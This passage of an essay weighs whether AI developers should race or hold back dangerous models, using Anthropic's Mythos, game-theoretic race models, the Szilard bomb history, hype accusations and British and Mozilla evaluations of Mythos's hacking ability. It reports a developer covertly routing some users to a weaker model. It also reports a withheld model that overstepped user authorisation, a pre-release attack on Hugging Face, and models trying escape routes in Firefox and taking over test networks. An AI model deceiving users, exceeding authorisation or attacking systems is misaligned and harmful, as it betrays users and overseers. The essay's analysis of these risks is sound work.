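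If a model is released to everyone on the same day, an attacker who finds a flaw can use it that afternoon, long before most users have installed a fix. Equal access would favour attackers for a while, even if it favoured defenders in the long run. Stimson concedes that "temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos". Leamer, who opposes broad limits on open-weight models, also says the worry about users removing the models' safeguards "has merit".

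Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. Programmers can read source code and correct a mistake in it, but nobody can read billions of parameters in the same way. Outsiders can freely test an open-weight model and study how it works, which is a real benefit, but if they discover that it's dangerous, its developer can't take back the copies.

Restricting access also needn't take money away from repairs, since Anthropic restricted Mythos and paid for some defensive work at the same time. Stimson's warning applies better to a government that controls who may use a model while cutting its own cybersecurity budget.

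### The objection to private gatekeepers

Leamer objects mainly to giving Anthropic so much authority, calling it "as narrow as it is undemocratic" to trust the company's judgement and treat its interests as those of the nation. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026), Wilcox makes the same objection more angrily and praises open-weight models for freeing small American companies from "a handful of Silicon Valley gatekeepers".

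Even readers who dislike the tone of these articles can see the problem. With Project Glasswing, a private company decided which organisations could look for holes in their own defences before attackers had a similar tool. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Someone in Brazil or Kenya might have chosen their own government's security agency over an American bank, but they had no say.

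The power of a gatekeeper can also be hard to see. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had a weaker model answer certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and told users when this happened. It did the same for requests that looked like attempts at distillation, but without telling users. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers saw this as a way to hobble open-source research and mislead users, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release. Stimson doesn't accuse the company of malice, but worries that less well-meaning companies will follow the precedent and decide who gets access to AI and what sort of answers they receive.

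These are good reasons for someone other than the developer to set the rules, but weaker reasons to release everything. A company that releases a dangerous model to the whole world also makes a private decision for everyone, without the consent of the people who could be attacked with it. A public body could publish criteria for access and hear appeals from applicants whom a developer turned away.

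Those who want to race disagree on who should decide. Sacks rejects any system in which the government approves models. He also refuses to suspend competition law for AI companies "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. That leaves each company to judge for itself, and Leamer objects to Anthropic doing so. Trump would put the president in charge. He wrote that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail AI needed, and The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports his claim that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

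Stimson is wary of that answer too. A president could also use the power to block unsafe models against a company he dislikes. The White House imposed its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after a public quarrel with the company over military use of Claude, so officials could have been punishing it as well as protecting the public.

### Whether developers can manage the risks

If the most serious warnings about AI are wrong, there is much less reason to hold back. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang replied that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called such warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science" (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). He thinks existing product liability and hacking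 laws are enough.

Sacks is less absolute than Huang, who wants to go as fast as possible. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic" but that caution was still necessary. "I think these risks can be managed," he said, and developers who can't make their products safe should step aside for those who can. He thinks companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge compensation claims and customers don't want models that behave unpredictably. So when Amodei proposed slowing down, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" and do it without waiting for new rules. But he opposes a general pause, which he thinks China would ignore.

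Trump has called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". By November he was telling Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as The Daily Jagran reports in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Huang is right that nobody has shown that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but he gave too little evidence to put the probability at exactly zero. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it feared hacking rather than extinction, and someone who rules out extinction can still fear an attack on a hospital or a power station.

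Liability also works best for harms that a company can afford. If Amodei is right that a group of AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, most companies couldn't pay for it all. A company that expects a smaller disaster to bankrupt it also has less reason to prevent a larger one. With open-weight models, victims might not know whom to sue, since a stranger could have removed the safeguards and run the model on a private machine.

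On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Sacks could fairly cite this as a developer managing a risk without a government telling it to. But OpenAI had still finished training a model that it could not trust to stay within those limits. Huang calls for speed but says that companies should never ship unsafe products. OpenAI met that condition by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but the condition doesn't cover harm that a model does before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

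## The case against racing as an answer to danger

Many people who believe the warnings about models like Mythos reach the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. They argue that if a model is too dangerous to release, companies and governments should agree on limits for everyone, because one company's restraint covers only its own model. Racing to build the next one leaves everyone less time to learn how such models behave.

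In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Much of the case against racing is an attempt to answer his argument.

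### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on the day Bessent spoke. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his resignation post, he tried to explain why people who fear a technology go on building it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race" (quoted in CTech). By his account, they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

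Anthropic's own staff hold this view of why they should build first. Samuel Marks, a former colleague who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly confirmed the account. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" when comparing it with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. But he worries that racing will force it to do so later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

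He also objects to who makes the decision. In the passages translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls entering the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat system, and says that doing so requires extraordinary confidence that no better option exists. He was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require temporarily banning improvements to models.

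Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his claim about cut corners is a prediction. His account of how people there reason is stronger evidence. If he is right, Anthropic's staff treat the carelessness of others as fixed, even though their own speed may be one of its causes.

### The case from self-interest

Coxon appeals to responsibility, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, address people who care only about their own country's interests. In the paper, a country races when its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Supporters of racing usually expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this for the sake of argument but still conclude that racers underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits and neglect the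 alternatives.

AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. An AGI with the wrong goals could seize power, or people could use an obedient one to do so. A country that feared losing the race could start a war to stop the winner. Rapid changes could pile up until society broke down, or people could hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors had. Alignment research deals directly with only the first of these. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take years to build, and speeding up AI development does little to speed up legislation or peace negotiations.

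War is the risk that supporters of a national lead most often leave out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI could help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting and every nuclear power more nervous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

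Their argument about safety research is the most relevant to withholding. Much of this research consists of testing models, for example to see whether they deceive people or can carry out a cyberattack. When a model fails a test, the result helps only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a close race may feel unable to. Racing also shortens the time for research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Even if researchers need powerful models to study, as Amodei argues, they also need time to study them.

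Winning the race may give a country a decisive advantage only if its lead is very large. For example, a country with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the model, copy it by distillation, or sabotage the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined state.

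The argument that a narrow lead gives little power is more persuasive about AGI than about Mythos. A government could do harm with a hacking model, without dominating the world, if nobody else had one for a few months. But if a narrow lead does give little power, losing narrowly is also less frightening, which weakens the main reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument by giving each outcome a numerical value. They ask readers to consider the order of the values, not their size.

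| What two countries do | Value as supporters of racing see it | Value after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the supporters' values, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the corrected values, a country gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

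But even with the corrected values, racing never does worse than holding back, since a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the table alone doesn't justify restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need to show that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race, and that cooperation has benefits of its own, and they argue for both. They are less sure about deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, because such a threat could start a war.

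### Winning with a system nobody controls

Developers can withhold a model only if they control it, so if nobody can control the model, it hardly matters who builds it first. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls a race to AGI "a suicide race". *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against Amodei's strategy of securing an AI lead for democracies, warns that "the only winners will be machines" in such a race between the United States and China.

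Some people inside the leading companies think this is a real possibility. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

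The objection doesn't apply to Mythos Preview in the same way, because Anthropic mostly kept control of that model and withheld it. The objection gets stronger as models become more capable, so someone could think that Anthropic was right to build Mythos first but wrong to expect the same approach to work for superintelligence.

Control is also a matter of degree. If a careful developer has a somewhat better chance of keeping control than a careless one, it still matters who is first. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shows what follows from this in an essay on "capability restraint", his term for limiting or slowing AI development when safety requires it.

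### Carlsmith on restraint

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, because rushing lowers the risk by ten points and gets it a future it prefers. But if the rival is willing to wait, rushing adds 40 points of risk.

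Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at 0. If both countries wait, the outcome is worth 90% of 70, or 63, to the country. Rushing while the rival waits is worth only 50, so the country should wait if it expects the rival to wait. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too, because being first is worth 50 and letting the rival win is worth 16.

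Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for hares if either doubts the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call superintelligence a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The result depends on how much the countries dislike each other. If the first country values its rival's future at nothing and a shared future at 50, waiting together is worth 45 and rushing alone is still worth 50, so it should rush even if it trusts the rival completely. Carlsmith warns of a worse case, in which one player doesn't believe in the danger at all and so wouldn't want a mutual slowdown even if it could have one.

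Carlsmith has several doubts about whether restraint would work between countries. Governments can monitor large data centres and the few companies that make advanced chips, but research on better methods is much easier to hide. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. To stop such projects for decades, governments would need a degree of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

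Inspection is also difficult, because somebody has to check that the next model is safe before countries let development resume, and inspectors from a rival country might steal its secrets. Carlsmith also fears that restraint could concentrate power in one project or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, and he thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit these risks. He still considers a few years of restraint possible and worth serious effort, alongside technical work on safety.

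Amodei proposes that democracies use a lead to spend time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Carlsmith points out that this may gain very little time if everyone else is racing, even if they are also racing for a lead to burn.

### How a race wears away safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this problem:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
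2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

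Each team then cuts its safety level until no team can gain by changing its own. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and Team A has a capability of 0.9 while Team B has 0.7. If A chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.3 (capability minus safety). B can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it nearly a 40% chance of a working AI and an expected payoff of about 0.4. If B lets A win, it has a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.3. So B cuts its safety to win, and A has to cut its own in response.

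This stops when A's safety reaches 0.4. To win, B would then have to cut its safety below 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth 40% of 0.5, which is also 0.2. B no longer gains by taking more risk, so A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

The same rule gives these chances of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

| A's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
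|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Supporters of building first can argue that a larger lead makes disaster less likely. With an enmity of 0.5, raising A's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Anthropic makes this argument when it says that a large American lead would let companies move more slowly.

Opponents can reply that racing may not lengthen A's lead. If both teams speed up equally, the lead stays at 0.2. If racing also raises the enmity between them from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Reducing enmity works at least as well as lengthening the lead. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk to 20%.

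The number of teams also matters, and a careful company that joins a race to win it adds one more. If every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two of five are usually closer in capability.

Each team in the model cuts safety because of its position, not its character, so the model can't support the claim that one country or company would be more careful than another in the same position. The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control the system, even the largest lead in the table would not bring the risk to zero.

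Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and the same range of capabilities, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose complete safety. If they know every team's capability, the average chance of disaster is about 42%. That seems to count against publishing test results and letting outside evaluators into AI companies.

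But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports the opposite finding by Fudenberg and Koh, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment. In one possible outcome, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster safety research and greater danger both make this more likely than an all-out race, but don't guarantee it.

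Other models give conflicting results on whether greater danger discourages racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players each choose to develop safely or unsafely throughout. If the maximum risk from unsafe development is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to develop unsafely. Between 52% and 92%, it is also stable for both to develop safely, and above 92% that is the only stable outcome. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse catastrophe gives rational players more reason to race.

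The two games differ in what a player gets by holding back. In the first, a player who develops safely keeps its earnings even if the other's unsafe project fails. In the second, a catastrophe hits everyone and the winner takes nearly all the prize, so a player who holds back gives up the prize and still faces the danger. Superintelligence would probably be more like the second game, which is why opponents of racing emphasize getting the other side to stop too.

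### Szilard, secrecy and the German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard tried both secrecy and racing. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. Szilard, who had fled Germany and was now in New York, realised that a splitting atom might release neutrons that split other atoms, and that such a chain reaction could power a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists not publish such results.

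Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their findings for a few weeks, but secrecy needed everyone's agreement, and Joliot-Curie's respected laboratory refused. In March and April it published evidence that uranium releases neutrons, and the Americans then published too. Before the end of April, German scientists had written to their government about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

Szilard then tried to get an American programme started before a German one could succeed. He helped write the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He also kept working for secrecy, with more success. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and American physicists began to screen papers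 before publication. In 1941 a German team measured impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Historians disagree about how much this mistake set Germany back.

The German bomb program turned out to be far behind the American one. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not come soon enough to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had achieved. The United States kept developing its own bomb and used it on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

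William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, has drawn lessons from this history for the race to AGI. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing". The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, but few others did. Szilard had helped start the programme but could not steer it. The petition he organised, asking President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the weapon, never reached Truman.

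Saunders concludes that anyone who races should write down in advance when they would stop, and should keep checking how close the rival is, so as not to "race your own shadow". Szilard had good reason to be afraid in 1939, because German scientists had discovered fission and he had no way of knowing how little their government would do with it. But the history shows that a race started by a reasonable fear can continue after the reason for it has gone.

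The comparison fails in several ways. Szilard tried to hide the knowledge that a weapon was possible, whereas Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and withheld only the model. (Even silence can reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin about it.) Szilard also feared a government at war and had nothing to sell, while AI companies compete for customers. Finally, a few months' warning would have protected a city from an atomic bomb much less than it can protect a web browser, because developers can patch software.

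AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that make racing look worse. An AI agent can do harm during testing, while a bomb does nothing until someone drops it. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. Saunders writes that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and Hubinger's estimate of the danger is more than a hundred times higher than 1 in 1,000.

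### Leaving the field to the less careful

The obvious objection is that if careful developers refuse to race, careless ones will build the dangerous systems anyway. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real drawback. A developer that drops out doesn't remove the risk posed by those that stay in, and it loses influence over how they behave.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless. They think no country faces such an opponent, because each side's choice affects the other's. In 2025 they argued that a race to AGI had not yet begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Their argument is out of date for American companies, whose staff now talk of a race. It may still hold for the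 Chinese government, whose published plans focus on getting industries to use AI.

The reply also assumes that careless developers would build dangerous models just as soon without a leader to copy. Saunders notes that this may not be true. "Whether slowing down would give China the lead" covers the evidence for China.

A developer can refuse to race and stay in business. Saunders suggests that it could stop trying to make its models more intelligent while making the existing ones more reliable and building products with them. Carlsmith adds that a developer that drops out of the race can spend more on safety research and share the results with everyone. But it would probably lose customers and some of its best researchers, and with less money it couldn't do as much research.

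Someone could also race reluctantly while pressing for common limits. Carlsmith's numbers support this if the other side won't wait, but only weakly, because a win by the careful country lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50%, while mutual restraint lowers it to 10%. On those numbers, even a modest chance of an agreement deserves a lot of effort. Saunders makes a similar judgement without numbers. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but he is more afraid of a contest in which both sides cut corners.

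The remaining case is an opponent who thinks there is no danger. Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, and a government that agreed with him would have little reason to accept limits for the sake of survival. It might accept them for other reasons, such as fear that terrorists would get hold of a model, or it might change its mind after an accident. Otherwise the careful side would have to choose between racing, falling behind, and using threats or sanctions. The build-first argument is strongest in this case, provided the careful side could control what it built.

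People who race because they see no alternative should at least have looked for one. Saunders says he saw one attempt at an alternative while he was at OpenAI, and it led to nothing. The company had also promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival, but he considered this clause mostly unrealistic.

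## Whether warnings of danger are publicity

People who want careful companies to race and people who want everyone to slow down both largely believe the warnings about models like Mythos, but many others don't. If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do, supporters of building first lose their best example of a dangerous model controlled by a careful company, and opponents of racing lose some of their evidence that the danger is close.

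When critics call a warning "hype" or "marketing", they may mean that the danger is smaller than the company claims, that the company is using scarcity to sell, that it can't afford to run the model for everyone, or that it wants rules that would burden its competitors. Testing a model can show whether its developer exaggerated the danger, but not the developer's motives. A company could have all of these commercial motives and still have built something dangerous.

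### Exaggeration and scarcity

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made one of the most specific complaints about exaggeration. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In comments the institute republished, she pointed out that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate for Mythos (how often it reports a flaw where there is none) and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also thought Anthropic was presenting its secrecy as a public service when the secrecy kept experts from checking its claims. In the same article, the AI expert Henry Ajder disagreed, calling the claims substantial and not "security theatre".

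False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all 10, but also flags a third of the sound functions, produces 3,330 false alarms. Its developer could truthfully announce that the model had found every flaw, but engineers would have to check 333 false alarms for each real flaw.

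flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, points out that the 244-page system card for Mythos contains no count of zero-days at all. The figure of "thousands" comes from Anthropic's announcements. Tom's Hardware called Mythos a "sales pitch" and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". On this view, calling a model too dangerous to release helps sales, because people want what they can't have and assume that a company with a frighteningly good secret model sells good models too. Investors may think the same way. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’*, a summary of press coverage, reports that sceptics saw the withholding as hype to lure investment. That week the US Treasury secretary called in the heads of major banks to discuss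 Mythos, which is attention Anthropic could hardly have got from an advertising campaign.

According to Mint, analysts at PitchBook, which sells research to investors, described calls for AI safety from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "tactical market strategies" rather than "genuine altruistic gestures". In October 2026 PitchBook published an analysis of Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. A company about to sell shares benefits if people think its products are powerful.

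Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he gains when customers and investors discount what Anthropic says. OpenAI has also done what he criticises. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, notes that OpenAI soon announced that its own GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for general release. In September Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, so PitchBook's analysts would now count him among the marketers. He could still be right about Anthropic, but his word alone is weak evidence.

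Bau and others also called the warning about GPT-2 publicity. A reader commenting on Schneier and Lie's essay described both warnings as "pure marketing hype". OpenAI overestimated how soon GPT-2 would do harm, but it was open about its doubts and about other researchers' ability to rebuild the model. A company trying to make its work look unique had good reason to hide that. The episode is better evidence that developers are bad at forecasting harm than that they lie about it.

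### Costs and competitors

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Ben Pouladian argued in *The Compute Confession* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the model for reasons that were "not primarily about safety" but about hardware. He thought Anthropic had built a model it couldn't afford to run. A month later, Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) that this accusation had grown louder, partly because Anthropic's existing services had become unreliable. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety.

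The shortage was probably real, as Understanding AI also suspected. Anthropic would have found a general release of such an expensive model especially hard to afford because it sells subscriptions. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 Claude plan bought $8,000 worth of tokens at list prices, so Anthropic would have had to give a very large subsidy to subscribers who used Mythos that heavily.

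But a shortage of computers could only explain why Anthropic limited access, not why it cited danger, since a company can raise its prices or start a waiting list without calling its model dangerous. The shortage is also hard to reconcile with the charge that scarcity was a sales technique, because a company that can't serve its existing customers gains less by attracting more. The two explanations are compatible mainly if Anthropic was trying to impress investors.

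The general release in June doesn't settle the matter. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such models and causing severe harm. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 with safeguards. In that time it may have finished the safeguards, as it said it hoped to, or found the computing capacity, or both.

PitchBook's analysts also make the charge about rules. According to Mint, they argue that outside audits, slower development and complicated regulation could keep out start-ups that build open-weight models. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would lose half its money. So a large company can ask for strict rules that apply equally to everyone and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

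Anthropic has also used a safety measure directly against competitors. The hidden restriction on Fable 5, which Anthropic soon made visible, targeted people building frontier language models. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it didn't want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards. That reason makes sense for a company worried about a race, but the restriction would also have handicapped its competitors without their knowing.

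Still, a rule that suits Anthropic may be a good rule. Schneier and Lie don't sell a model like Mythos, and they also want independent audits of such models.

### Thompson on sincerity

Ben Thompson begins *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, by sympathising with the cynics. He asks why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable at all and then fought a government that was doing "exactly what you claim to want".

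Thompson also shows how often Anthropic's safety decisions suit its business. When it released Fable, Anthropic began keeping records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers whose records it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the records to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on them. Thompson suspects it eventually will, because records of real work are very valuable for improving models. He also expects Anthropic to restrict its API in the name of safety while it sells more of its own products directly to users, which would be more profitable than supplying models to other software companies.

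Thompson nevertheless thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief lets them make one convenient decision after another with a clear conscience. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right.

Thompson doesn't find this reassuring. A cynical company would drop a safety measure that stopped being profitable, but he fears that a sincere one will feel entitled to control everyone else, including the US government. Showing that Anthropic means what it says therefore answers Altman's objection but not Thompson's.

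### What the British testers found

The best independent evidence on Mythos is the evaluation that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute had early access to the model, and its task was to measure what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had run the same tests on other developers' models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with them fairly.

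Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". On the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in a row. The institute therefore built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control. It estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. It told each model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

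Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a site with industrial control systems. It got stuck on the site's ordinary computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, the three successes are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

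In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Kumail Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Simon Willison (2026) took the April evaluation as support for Anthropic's claims. He also relayed Drew Breunig's observation that models got further the more the institute spent on tokens. If that holds outside the laboratory, the danger from a model like Mythos depends partly on the attacker's budget, and defenders have to outspend attackers to stay safe.

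### The Firefox fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried an early version of Mythos on its own code. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the first announcement, in which Mozilla reported that Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of the browser and Mythos to fixes for 271 in a later one. Schneier called this "an extraordinary number".

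Two weeks later Mozilla gave details in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April altogether, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423. Mozilla's staff had found another 111, about a third of them with Mythos, a third with other AI models and a third by other methods. Including the 271, Mythos accounted for a little over 300 of the month's fixes.

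More than 100 people contributed code to this effort. Mozilla is unlikely to have had them fix bugs that weren't real, so the fixes are better evidence than a count of unverified flaws from a model. Mozilla also published 12 of the bug reports early so that outsiders could judge them.

However, Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that cause certain kinds of crash, whether or not anyone has a working attack, because it assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. In Mozilla's logs, AI models also repeatedly tried and failed to escape through a route that its engineers had closed after earlier bug reports by redesigning part of the browser.

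The comparison between 22 and 271 also exaggerates how much better Mythos was. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and better techniques for using them. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own system that directed models around the code, tested the possible bugs they reported and discarded those it couldn't reproduce. Opus 4.6 also found many previously unknown flaws with that system. To separate the two causes, Mozilla would have to run both models through the same system on the same code.

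### Smaller models and the same flaws

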